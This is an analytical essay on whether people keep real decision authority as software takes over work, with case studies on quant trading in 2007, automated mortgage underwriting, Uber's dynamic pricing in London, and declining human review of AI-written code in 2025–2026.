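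A follow-up by Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades to refine the timing. The selling appears to have started in July, with a sharp burst from the opening of trading to 1 p.m. on Monday 6 August. From 8 August, firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell also withdrew money from the market. Khandani and Lo had said in their first paper that some people in the industry knew what had happened, but they now doubted it, because even those directly involved may not have seen the wider situation.

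Some of the cuts may have been automatic. Khandani and Lo mention both decisions to reduce borrowing and stop-loss policies, which require a fund to sell after losses of a certain size. If a policy triggered the sale, people had made the decision months earlier, when they chose the threshold. If a manager decided to sell that week, the manager was using stopping power directly. In both cases, managers controlled their own fund's positions, but nobody controlled the combined effect of many funds selling the same shares. The later EU rules address this only partly, by requiring firms to be able to shut down a program without creating disorderly trading.

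Jim Simons, the mathematician who founded Renaissance, argued that people should not override the fund's trading model at all. *Jim Simons* (Hopkins, 2021) transcribes part of a lecture in which he said that "we never override the computer". He explained that a fund can test a model on past prices but cannot test whether the boss would have come in one day and changed his mind. If people intervene unpredictably, the historical test no longer describes the fund. Simons also told the *New Yorker* that he "never overrode the model", according to Crossing Wall Street's *The New Yorker Profiles Jim Simons*.

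Published accounts of August 2007 do not fit this easily, and they also disagree with each other:

- Jewish Insider's *In new book, Greg Zuckerman tells the story of hedge fund manager* (2019) describes Zuckerman's biography of Simons, according to which Simons decided to sell some of the firm's share positions until the market settled. Some colleagues complained afterwards that profits would have been larger if he had not overridden the system. He replied, "I'd make the same decision again."
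- The Reformed Broker's *The Billion-Dollar Lesson* (2016) quotes an earlier press account, in which Renaissance's Medallion fund lost almost $1 billion, about a fifth of its value, within days. Its executives were preparing to reduce their positions but had not yet done so when the market recovered.

Simons may have sold positions in one fund and not in another, since Zuckerman's account covers both Medallion and a fund for outside investors. Both accounts are secondhand, and neither is enough to settle the question.

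Simons's rule and Zuckerman's story may also be compatible. Changing individual trades because they look wrong replaces the model's choices about particular shares with a person's judgment. Reducing the money behind all the trades leaves those choices alone and changes only the capital, which people always controlled. On this reading, Simons gave up case decisions and kept strategic control. His colleagues apparently did not accept the distinction, since they called what he did an override.

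Renaissance's staff presumably almost never overrode their trading model in ordinary weeks, but this was a deliberate policy of people who had designed the model, unlike a Cigna doctor's batch approvals. The two cases differ in whether the people can change the model and whether they have ever stopped it. If Zuckerman is right, the events of August 2007 are evidence that Renaissance's staff could intervene.

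Simons's intervention may or may not have been wise. Suppose a fund's positions have lost $1 billion and will either regain $600 million or lose another $600 million. Selling half beforehand gives up $300 million of the gain in the first case and avoids $300 million of the loss in the second. The colleagues who complained knew which case had occurred, but Simons had to decide without knowing, and according to Zuckerman he did not know if the firm could survive much more in losses.

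### When software also proposes the strategy

In all these cases, people chose the strategies. An AI system that searches for and proposes strategies would affect the rule-setting that stock desks kept after the job losses. There is little public information on how far this has gone. The Goldman counts stop in 2018, and hedge funds rarely disclose their methods, a problem Khandani and Lo noted in 2007. An analyst would need staff counts from quantitative firms that include researchers, engineers and data suppliers, because the title "trader" no longer identifies the relevant staff.

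Existing rules partly determine who approves such strategies. In the EU, a person designated by senior management must authorize any trading program that leads to the execution of orders, whether a colleague or an AI system designed it. The firm's staff must also have enough technical knowledge of the strategies it runs, a requirement a fund would struggle to meet if its employees could not explain an AI system's strategy. But the authorization and testing requirements do not apply to a program that only recommends trades for people to carry out by hand. The automated share of trades would then be zero, even if people followed every recommendation.

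The US market access rule instead regulates the orders that reach an exchange and the limits on them, so a broker can comply even if no one has approved the strategy behind the orders.

As with loan officers, the real authority of people who approve trading strategies depends on having time to judge each one. Someone who reviews strategies for 400 minutes a day over 20 days can spend 40 minutes on each of 200 proposals, but only four on each of 2,000.

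Good test results can mislead the approver. Suppose a system tests 1,000 strategies on past prices and only 20 have any real value. The test passes 80% of the valuable strategies, but also 5% of the worthless ones, which happened to fit those prices. The approver receives 16 valuable strategies and 49 worthless ones, all with impressive results. If the approver accepted them all, about three-quarters of the new strategies would be worthless.

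If the firm instead requires a second test, with the same pass rates, on prices the system has not used, about 13 valuable strategies and two or three worthless ones remain. The person who insisted on the second test has far more influence on what the firm trades than the person who signs the approvals. An analyst looking for human authority in such a firm should therefore ask who sets the tests and whether the system can choose the data it is tested on.

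Renaissance has long run something like this with human proposals. Simons, the firm's founder, told the *New Yorker* that he had recently suggested simplifying the historical data behind one of its algorithms, and that the idea had not worked. That failure does not suggest he had lost control of the firm. With AI proposals, however, the same software might generate the strategy, run the test and write the summary that the approver reads.

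Firms can also run a planted-error test on their approvers, by mixing in strategies that a programmer has fitted to random numbers.

Regulators who survey firms about autonomous decisions face the same problem of definition. The SMARS router made millions of decisions without a person, and a firm asked whether such a router is autonomous could reasonably answer yes or no. Regulators would learn more by asking separately who chooses the strategies, who sets the capital limits and who can halt a program.

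The overlap that hurt funds in 2007 could also return if several firms use similar AI models and data to search for strategies, because the resulting strategies may resemble each other more than the firms realize. Each approver would see only their own firm's proposals, and could review them all carefully without learning that a dozen competitors were about to buy the same shares.

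## Mortgage lending and ride-hailing: two further tests of job growth

In content moderation, jobs grew for several years while software took over more of the decisions. That could be peculiar to social media, so it helps to check other sectors, such as US mortgage lending and ride-hailing. Software now makes many of the decisions in both, and both employed far more people a decade after the software arrived than before. The two sectors grew for quite different reasons.

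### A formula for judging borrowers

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are companies that the US government set up to support home lending. They buy mortgages from banks and mortgage companies rather than lending to home buyers themselves, so a lender that wants to sell them its loans has to meet their standards.

Before 1990, underwriters, the lenders' staff who judge whether a loan is too risky, applied such standards by hand. *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2019) describes how they checked each application against fixed limits on the size of the loan relative to the home's value and on the borrower's payments relative to income. An application within every limit was easy to approve. If it missed one, the underwriter had to judge whether something else, such as an excellent credit history, made up for it.

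In the early 1990s, some lenders wrote programs that imitated underwriters' reasoning. The programs were quick and consistent, but by 1995 people in the industry doubted their accuracy because nobody had shown that the reasoning was sound. Mortgage defaults are rare, and few underwriters had seen enough of them to learn which weaknesses mattered most.

Other firms used records of past loans to estimate which features predicted default. Credit scores and the size of the loan relative to the home's value predicted it well, but the ratio of payments to income hardly did. Foote and colleagues explain that many borrowers default when they lose income and also owe more than their home would sell for. Someone who loses a job can't afford the payments even if those payments were only a small part of the old salary.

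Freddie Mac put these findings into a one-page form for a program that served lower-income borrowers. The form added or subtracted risk units for each feature of a loan, and a loan with 15 units or fewer met the company's standard. The paper scores three hypothetical loans:

| | Loan as share of home value | Credit score | Debt payments as share of income | Other features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
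| Loan A | 90% (0) | Over 790 (−16) | Over 50.5% (+30) | None that count | 14, accepted |
| Loan B | 90% (0) | 640 (+17) | Below 32.6% (0) | None that count | 17, too risky |
| Loan C | 99.5% (+13) | Over 790 (−16) | 50.5% (+18) | Five months' savings (−6), adjustable rate (+6) | 15, accepted |

Loan A passes even though debt payments take more than half of the borrower's income, above the traditional limit of 36%. Loan B is within that limit but fails because of the borrower's credit score.

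Freddie Mac then tested the form against underwriters, using about 1,000 loans that it had bought from one lender and that its quality staff had flagged as doubtful. Scoring 700 of them with the form took a few hours, while underwriters took six months to review all 1,000. Each method rated about half the loans acceptable. Over the next three years, the foreclosure rate on loans that failed the form was almost three times the rate on loans that passed. The loans the underwriters rejected performed about as well as the ones they approved.

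In a later comparison on the same loans, the underwriters accepted 51.6% and Freddie Mac's 1995 software accepted 44.8%. They disagreed on 48% of the loans, about what one would expect if their judgments were unrelated.

Freddie Mac was testing its own product. Every loan had also already been approved by a lender, so the contest measured how well people re-examined doubtful cases, which is harder than judging ordinary applications. But the gap is too wide for these points to explain fully. The underwriters had real authority over doubtful loans and apparently had not used it well.

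### What lenders' staff could still decide

In 1995 Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae gave lenders software built on such formulas, called Loan Prospector and Desktop Underwriter respectively. A loan officer typed in details of the borrower and the loan. If Loan Prospector returned "accept", Freddie Mac would buy the loan without further analysis. If it returned "caution" or "refer", the lender had to investigate further before offering the loan for sale.

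| Decision | Kind | Before 1995 | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which risks Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac will accept | Rule-setting | The two companies, in written guidelines | The two companies, in formulas that lenders cannot inspect |
| Whether a typical application qualifies | Case decision | The lender's underwriter | Software |
| Whether a doubtful application qualifies | Case decision | The lender's underwriter | The underwriter, if the software does not accept it |
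| Whether to make the loan at all | Case decision | The lender | The lender, which must keep the loan or find another buyer if it does not qualify |

By 2000, Freddie Mac's software accepted more than 87% of the same loans, up from 44.8% five years before, so the share that needed a person's judgment fell from 55% to about 13%. Lending would have had to grow more than fourfold to give underwriters as many loans to judge. These loans were not a typical mix, but the direction is clear. People at Freddie Mac chose to widen the range of loans the software accepted as they gained confidence in the model. Borrowers in this larger group still fell 90 days behind less often than those the underwriters had accepted.

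Lenders' staff also controlled the data that went into the software. Borrowers and brokers sometimes overstated incomes, according to Foote and colleagues. In five states, incomes on mortgage records in 2005 and 2006 were up to 30% higher than incomes in Census data, compared with no more than 10% in 2000. Part of the gap arose legitimately, because borrowers who need larger loans document more sources of income. But an officer who can change an input can sometimes get the answer he wants, and the automated share then overstates how much the software decided. The formulas gave income little weight, which would have limited the effect.

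Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could also make a lender buy back a loan that broke their guidelines. They did this more often after house prices fell, and lenders responded by following the guidelines more carefully. An underwriter who departed from the guidelines therefore risked the employer's money, which is a strong version of the penalty for disagreeing.

Lenders complained that they could not see how the software reached its results. In mid-2000 the two companies published some information, and Freddie Mac listed 14 factors and named the three most important, but neither company released its formulas. Authority over American mortgage risk had moved from underwriters at many lenders to modelers and managers at two companies, who had strategic control.

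### Faster loans, and jobs that followed the housing market

The software's effect on speed is easiest to see in refinancing, where a borrower replaces one mortgage with another. Foote and colleagues used confidential records of application and completion dates, and adjusted for the lender's size, the volume of applications and other factors. Processing times for refinancing fell sharply between 1995 and 1998 and drifted lower until 2005. They rose after 2007, when lenders became more careful and new disclosure rules arrived, but remained about ten business days shorter than before 1995. Processing times for home-purchase loans did not fall in the same way, because buyers and sellers often choose a closing date that suits their move.

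Automating the main lending decision did not make mortgages cheap to produce. Scoring a loan costs almost nothing compared with an underwriter's review, but lenders also pay for sales commissions, document checks and compliance. The Mortgage Bankers Association, the lenders' trade body, has put the average cost of producing a mortgage at more than $10,000 in recent years.

Employment followed the amount of lending. Nonbank mortgage companies and mortgage brokers employed about 500,000 people at the peak of the housing boom, far more than in the mid-1990s, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' payroll survey.

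| Period | Lending | Jobs at nonbank lenders and brokers | Who judged most applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 to about 2005 | Grew strongly | Rose to about 500,000 | Moved from underwriters to software |
| 2006 to 2010 | Collapsed | Fell by about half | Software |
| 2020 to 2023 | Refinancing surged, then dried up | Rose, then fell | Software |

In the first row, jobs and authority moved in opposite directions: jobs rose while lenders' staff lost authority. But the housing boom explains most of the job growth. The number of new loans for home purchases rose steadily from 1990 to 2005 and fell sharply after 2007. Because average loan sizes grew at every income level, Foote and colleagues attribute the boom of the 2000s to a widespread belief that house prices would keep rising. Automated underwriting seems to have raised demand somewhat in the 1990s. Looser limits on payments relative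 to income helped people whose earnings were likely to grow, and home ownership increased especially among young college graduates. That effect is probably too small to explain why the industry's workforce roughly doubled.

The later rows are at least as useful to anyone who relies on job figures. Half the mortgage lending jobs disappeared in a few years, while the software went on judging applications as before. An analyst who used the job losses to date the loss of human control would have been about ten years too late.

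Official figures also can't show what happened to underwriters. The payroll series for nonbank lenders omits banks' own mortgage departments, and the US list of occupations groups loan underwriters with loan officers, many of whom mainly find customers and arrange loans. The number of people who judged risk could therefore have fallen throughout the boom while the total rose.

### When software takes the expert part of a job

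Jobs can grow after automation because of a housing boom, or because automation makes the job easier to enter. Autor and Thompson argue in *Expertise* (2025) that the effect on jobs and pay depends on which part of the work software takes over. If it takes over the expert part, more people can do what is left, so employment rises and pay falls. If it takes over the simple part, the remaining work is harder, so fewer people qualify and pay rises.

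In their model, workers' expertise is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each occupation is ranked by its hardest task. Software can do all expert tasks up to a level I, and a worker must be able to do all the other tasks in the occupation. An occupation ranked at or below I is therefore open to everyone, while one ranked above I still requires its full level of expertise. If I rises from 0.3 to 0.5, an occupation ranked 0.4 goes from being open to the top 60% of workers to being open to everyone, and newcomers pull its pay down. An occupation ranked 0.8 is still open only to the top 20%, who now spend less time on easier tasks and produce more.

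Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 US occupations from 1980 to 2018. They compared government descriptions of each occupation's tasks from 1977 and 2018, using software that matches sentences by meaning, to find which tasks had gone and which were new. They measured expertise by vocabulary. A task counts as expert if its description uses words that are rare in ordinary English and typical of one field, such as plumbing or ornithology. Two groups of clerks whose routine work computers took over illustrate the result:

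| Occupation | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Hourly pay after inflation, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Software took over basic bookkeeping, while accounting clerks still handled the problems. Inventory clerks kept counting and stocking after software took over their price calculations and stock records.

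Across all the occupations, a rise of one standard deviation in required expertise was associated with about 18% higher pay. A rise of a tenth of a standard deviation was associated with about 5% lower employment over a decade, relative to other occupations. Separately from expertise, occupations with 10% more tasks had about 14% more jobs. To get closer to cause and effect, Autor and Thompson also predicted each occupation's change from the routine tasks it had in 1977, which computers were likely to take over. They again found that pay rose where those tasks were simple and fell where they were expert.

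Contrary to the theory's prediction, jobs for telephone operators and some machine operators collapsed, probably because of automation and foreign trade. The model assumes that every occupation keeps some simple tasks that software cannot do, and that demand is elastic. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that saturated demand, the pattern Bessen found in textiles and steel, could also explain the loss of accounting jobs.

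Mortgage lending fits the theory only loosely. Software took over judging risk, which was the expert part of the work, and many people entered the industry. But the housing boom would have drawn them in anyway, and a comparison of 1980 with 2018 leaves out both the boom and the crash.

The theory measures what a worker must know but leaves out authority, and an expert worker can still have little to decide. Cigna's medical directors still need a medical license to sign refusals, so their required expertise has not fallen, yet they may have little real authority over the refusals. The 39% rise in accounting clerks' pay does not show whether a clerk can overrule the accounting software. Sometimes expertise and authority do fall together. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) quotes an undercover worker at an Amazon warehouse in 2013 who complained that "we don't think for ourselves".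 The same system there reduced both judgment and skill, but a measure of vocabulary in task descriptions would pick up only the loss of skill.

### More drivers for the same trips

Ride-hailing gives a cleaner test of the entry effect, because the number of drivers rose without a boom on the scale of US housing. Uber launched in London in 2012. The number of private hire drivers licensed by Transport for London, who drive pre-booked cars including Uber's, rose from roughly 65,000 in 2013 to about 115,000 in 2017. The number of black taxi drivers, about 25,000 at the start, did not fall much at first, so the city's total number of drivers grew by about half over those four years. By the mid-2020s, there were fewer than 20,000 black taxi drivers.

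These are counts of licenses. Some license holders rarely drive, and some of Uber's recruits had already driven for local minicab firms. Uber had about 100,000 drivers across the UK by the time of *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, a University of Oxford study by Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025).

Satellite navigation is part of the explanation, and it fits Autor and Thompson's theory well. London's black taxi drivers spend years memorizing the city's streets for an exam called the Knowledge, but anyone can now get a route from a phone. Autor and Thompson suggest in their essay that an "Uber-like disruption" of medicine and other professions could benefit the wider workforce by lowering barriers to entry.

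Headcount can also grow when each driver has fewer paid hours, which has nothing to do with expertise. Uber pays UK drivers from the time they accept a trip until they drop off the passenger, but not while they wait for an offer. An extra driver therefore costs the company very little and shortens passengers' waits. In the headcount formula, the minutes each worker supplies are fixed, but here they can shrink. If passengers need 1,000 hours of driving a day, a fall in each driver's paid hours from six to four raises the number of drivers needed from 167 to 250, an increase of half with no additional trips.

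In ride-hailing, software also took over a different job from the one that grew, whereas in moderation, software and reviewers divided the same decisions. Ride-hailing software replaced the dispatchers and owners of minicab firms, who were far fewer than the drivers, and people still do all the driving in these figures. Jobs and automation could therefore rise together without a surge in demand to offset the jobs lost to software.

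### Who sets the price, gives out trips and removes drivers

| Decision | London black taxi | Traditional minicab firm | Uber in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Transport for London sets the meter rates | The firm's owner | Software, under rules that Uber's staff choose |
| Driver's share of the fare | The driver keeps it and pays the costs | The owner and driver agree on terms | Software, trip by trip since 2023 |
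| Who gets a trip | Passenger and driver meet in the street or at a rank | A dispatcher, by radio or phone | Software offers it, and the driver may decline |
| Removal of a driver | Transport for London can revoke the license, and the driver can appeal to a court | The firm, or Transport for London | Uber can close the account, and Transport for London can revoke the license |

Drivers never had much say over price. A public body sets black taxi fares, and at minicab firms the owner used to set them. So ride-hailing moved authority over fares mostly from a public regulator and many small owners to one company. Taxi drivers do choose where and when to look for passengers, and they know in advance what a trip will pay. Autor and Thompson's data also show a loss of skill among US dispatchers of all kinds, whose more expert tasks had disappeared by 2018.

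People at Uber still have strategic control, but none of them sets the price of a particular trip. They decided to replace the pricing system in 2023, and the company's chief executive told investors that the aim was "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver".

Drivers have formal authority to decline trips, but its real value is uncertain. In a workshop, drivers told the Oxford researchers that they suspected the software of sending fewer offers to people who had just refused some. One said this pushed drivers to accept trips that did not suit them. The researchers found that drivers whose pay held up after 2023 tended to have somewhat higher acceptance rates. They describe this analysis as exploratory, and it can't separate a penalty for refusing from the fact that drivers who accept more trips spend less time waiting.

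Errors do the most harm when they lead to a driver's removal, and in 2023 an Amsterdam court found that Uber's human reviewers contributed little to removal decisions.

### Pay records from 258 Uber drivers

The Oxford study is unusual because it used Uber's own data. Under UK data protection law, people can demand a copy of the data a company holds on them. Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that represents gig workers, helped 258 drivers request theirs, and the drivers volunteered records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The researchers compared the periods before and after Uber introduced "dynamic pricing". Until early 2023, fares depended on time and distance, and Uber kept a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. Under dynamic pricing, software sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately, using factors that Uber does not fully disclose.

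Drivers' average hourly pay depends heavily on whether waiting for trips counts as work. An employment tribunal ruled that it does, and the UK Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 2021, but Uber counts only the time after a driver accepts a trip.

| Average pay per hour, adjusted for inflation | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
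| Uber's definition | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

These figures do not subtract fuel, insurance or other costs. Dividing the first row by the second gives the share of logged-in time that was paid, which fell from about 60% to 53%. The increase in waiting therefore accounts for roughly four-fifths of the drop in hourly pay. This suggests that the main cause was the number of drivers relative to passengers rather than the pay for each trip.

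Of the 114 drivers with records for the whole of both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The researchers report that hourly pay fell more for these 114 than for all drivers, but the printed figures show a drop of only 8%, from £18.52 to £17.07. The most likely reason is that they adjusted the figures for all drivers for inflation but not the figures for the 114.

Uber has defended its share of fares by pointing out that it stays stable when averaged over a week. In the study, the mean did stay at 25%, but the median rose to 29%. Uber took more than half of some fares, and its share was larger on more expensive ones. If Uber kept 15% of a £10 fare and 35% of a £40 fare, for example, its mean share would be 25%, but it would have kept £15.50 out of £50, or 31%. Uber's average revenue after driver pay, per hour that a driver was working, rose by 38%, from £8.47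 in the period to early 2022 to £11.70 after the change. Some of that increase may reflect inflation and the pandemic.

A smaller US dataset gives a similar figure. *FairFare* (2025) collected data on 76,625 rides from 45 drivers and found that fees made up 30% of what customers paid.

The weakest part of the Oxford study is its test of whether drivers could still predict their pay. The researchers trained a model on one year's trips, used it to predict pay in a later year, and scored it by R-squared, which is 1 for perfect predictions and below 0 if the model does worse than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023. The researchers conclude that drivers' experience had lost much of its value. However, models trained on 2016 and 2017 scored 0.68 and 0.79 on 2023, and models trained on 2019 scored 0.83 on 2024.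 If the new pricing had made old experience useless, those older models should have failed too. The extreme result may come from something particular to the data for the years just before the change, such as a field whose meaning Uber had altered in 2022.

The BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline* reported that the study suggested dynamic pricing had led to higher fares and lower earnings. The researchers are more careful about cause, since passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers all changed at about the same time, and the study cannot separate their effects from those of the software. Drivers who sign up with an advocacy group may also have had more trouble with Uber than other drivers.

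Uber rejected the findings, with a spokesperson saying "we do not recognise the figures in this report", according to TaxiPoint, a trade news site. The spokesperson also said that UK drivers took home over £1 billion between January and March 2025. Divided among about 100,000 drivers, £1 billion is around £770 a week each, but the statement gives no hours, so hourly pay could be either good or poor. Uber could settle much of the dispute by publishing average pay per logged-in hour for all its drivers.

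### The EU's rules on human oversight of platforms

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, sets out what people must do when software manages platform workers. It covers several of the same points as the checks on real authority.

- A person must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account.
- Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their automated systems. Those people need the training and authority to override decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or punish them for doing so.
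- At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, with workers' representatives taking part.
- Workers can demand an explanation of an automated decision and ask for a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks.

Under the rule on accounts, a person is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because the account stays open until someone acts to close it. The directive lets software set pay and allocate trips. The platform must tell workers the main factors behind these decisions and review them on request, so a person is at most a switch, usually acting after the trip is over.

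The directive does not set a minimum time per case. A platform could formally comply by hiring reviewers who approve each closure in seconds, although a court might decide, as the Amsterdam court did, that such reviews are symbolic. The protection for reviewers who disagree with the system is more promising, because it removes a common reason to go along with it.

Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists the laws each state has reported, but a reported law may leave out part of the directive, in which case the Commission can take the state to court. The drivers in the Oxford study will not benefit directly, because the UK has left the EU.

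## Software development and AI research: applying the test while the work is changing

Mortgage lenders and ride-hailing companies automated long enough ago for analysts to study the results. Software development is still changing, since AI tools wrote little of the code at most companies before 2025. The same test therefore gives a provisional answer for software, and some of the evidence comes from companies that sell the tools. The test also covers AI research because AI companies build the systems that other sectors hand decisions to.

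### Fewer young developers, more older ones

The most detailed job figures come from ADP, a US payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP records up to June 2026 and divides occupations into five groups by how much of their work AI could do. Software developers are in the most exposed group, where employment across all ages grew by about 4% after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, compared with about 6% for the whole sample.

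For workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the most exposed jobs is about 19% lower than if it had grown as much as in the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, last updated in July 2026, shows large declines in employment among software developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups and growth among older developers. Total developer employment could still be rising. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of all jobs in the sample in November 2022. If they held a similar share of developer jobs and lost 30% of them, 2.4% growth in jobs among all other developers would make up the loss.

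Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the employment gap for young workers. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before ChatGPT, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they find that most of the mismatch between ADP's data and the surveys is in education, health care and public administration, so the mismatch may matter less for software.

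The sample has more serious limits for measuring headcount. It covers full-time employees of firms that ADP has followed since January 2021, so it leaves out freelancers, vendors' staff abroad and firms founded later. Most AI start-ups are therefore missing. Anthropic and OpenAI each grew from several hundred employees in 2023 to thousands by late 2025, but those totals include sales and office staff, so they do not show how many developers the companies added.

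The measured change in jobs also depends on which occupation is counted. US employment of "programmers" fell by 27.5% between 2023 and 2025, while employment of "software developers", whose work involves more design, fell by 0.3%, according to *IEEE Spectrum* figures cited by IntuitionLabs (2026). Programmers are by far the smaller group, so combined employment fell only slightly.

### What the shares of AI-written code count

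The companies' best-known figures describe who writes the code, and they use different definitions.

| Who reported it | Share written by AI | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Google, April 2026 | 75% | New code |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines merged into production that Anthropic can trace to Claude |
| Anthropic's leaders, in public estimates | 90% or more | All code, including scripts and experiments |

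Merging code means adding it to the shared version that a company builds on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, explains that the 80% figure is conservative, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025.

None of these figures measures decision authority. Suppose an engineer tells Claude to retry a failed payment three times and then alert the customer, and Claude writes 200 lines that do so. Another engineer asks Claude to make payments more reliable, and Claude chooses the number of retries and which failures the customer hears about. AI wrote all of the code in both cases, but in the second it also made choices that the first engineer kept. So the analyst has to separate the decisions:

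| Decision | Kind | Who holds it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What to build, or which experiment to run | Rule-setting | People, with growing advice from AI |
| How to write the code | Case decision | Increasingly AI |
| Whether a change is merged | Case decision | People, AI reviewers or both |
| Whether an AI agent may take an action | Stopping power, for one action | Often monitoring software |
| Whether to halt a training run or a release | Stopping power | Executives |

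The third row is the closest equivalent to a loan officer's signature, and one company's records allow a partial test of it.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that waits for approval. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not take part in the analysis.

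| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests written per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that were merged | 91% | 85% |
| Reviewed by at least one person other than the author | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | About 39% | About 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |

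Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. Comparing each developer with coworkers in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI tools raised output by a factor of about 1.46. They treat the size of this effect as uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

Headcount also rose. The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while pull requests per person grew 2.09-fold, which implies that about 48% more people were writing code. Some of them may have been managers who returned to programming, since AI raised managers' output more than anyone else's.

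People did more reviewing, while the human share of review fell. If the earlier percentages apply to early 2025, the number of changes reviewed by a second person rose about 2.4-fold (3.1 × 68 ÷ 89), and the number that received a written comment rose by about two-thirds. The invented posts example had the same pattern.

The pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each handled about twice as many pull requests. The company handled the extra work partly with AI reviewers and, near the end of the period, by letting software approve some changes. Changes that received a careful human review were merged no faster. The slowest tenth took more than 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the surge.

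A missing second review may matter more now than it did before AI. When developers wrote changes by hand, at least one person knew what was in them. A developer who submits Claude's code may have read it closely or hardly at all, and the records do not show which.

Some evidence suggests that the remaining reviews are real. He et al. compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Those labeled as AI-written were no less likely to receive a human review, drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge. Reviewers who approved everything immediately would not leave extra comments or cause a delay, though the delay could also come from a longer queue.

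### Why steady quality figures do not settle it

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, when it should have risen if people were carelessly approving bad code. Once He and colleagues controlled for how busy developers were, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature after an AI-written change.

Merge and revert rates are ambiguous in the same way as the override rate. A merge rate of 85% could mean that reviewers turned down more bad work than before or that authors abandoned more of their own attempts. The revert rate depends on four things:

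Revert rate = share of changes with a fault × share of faults that review misses × share of missed faults that someone notices × share of noticed faults that the company fixes by reverting

The invented cases below combine the last two shares into one. All four produce the same revert rate.

| Invented case | Changes with a fault | Faults people catch | Faults AI reviewers catch | Faulty changes merged | Share of those reverted | Revert rate |
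|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewers | 5% | 60% | None | 2% | Half | 1% |
| Better code, routine approval | 2.5% | 20% | None | 2% | Half | 1% |
| AI reviewers do the checking | 5% | None | 60% | 2% | Half | 1% |
| Routine approval, faults unnoticed | 5% | 20% | None | 4% | A quarter | 1% |

People have most of the real authority over merging code at the first company and almost none at the third. The second and third companies could be run quite safely. The fourth is accumulating faults that will appear later, perhaps after the study ends.

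More data could separate these cases. If experienced engineers thoroughly re-reviewed a random sample of merged changes, they would find faults in about 2% of them in each of the first three cases and about 4% in the last. Planted faults would distinguish the first three, because human reviewers who could not see the AI reviewer's comments would catch about 60, 20 and none out of 100, respectively. The company could also publish the time reviewers spend per line and trace each customer incident to the change that caused it. He and colleagues had no issue-tracker records or file-level data, and they say that their measures miss incidents and long-term maintenance problems. They report only that they found no sudden drop in quality.

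Anthropic has run something close to a planted-fault test on its own code. It ran its AI reviewer over past changes and found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. People had missed all of these bugs, so the test measures what the AI adds to human review. Before removing human reviewers, a company would need to know how often the AI misses bugs that people catch, which this test cannot measure.

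### Review at other organizations

He and colleagues studied an unusually enthusiastic company with no limit on its AI budget, and they regard its gains as an upper bound. Elsewhere, the loss of human review sometimes looks smaller and sometimes larger.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organizations, including 179 prominent AI developers. By the end of the period, 17% of pull requests showed traceable use of AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use throughout the period, and the share for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, which suggests that a small number of prolific people accounted for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many AI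 agents at once, the share of pull requests reviewed by someone else fell from about half in early 2024 to less than 30% later, or to 40% when counting only repositories active throughout.

Recorded review is even rarer in open-source projects, where volunteers often maintain the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests that AI agents wrote in popular projects. AI agents also wrote 72% of the review comments on these pull requests. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged changes that a person and an AI tool produced together received no comment or review from anyone else. A maintainer can read a change without leaving a record, so the share of changes that nobody checked is lower than these figures by an unknown amount.

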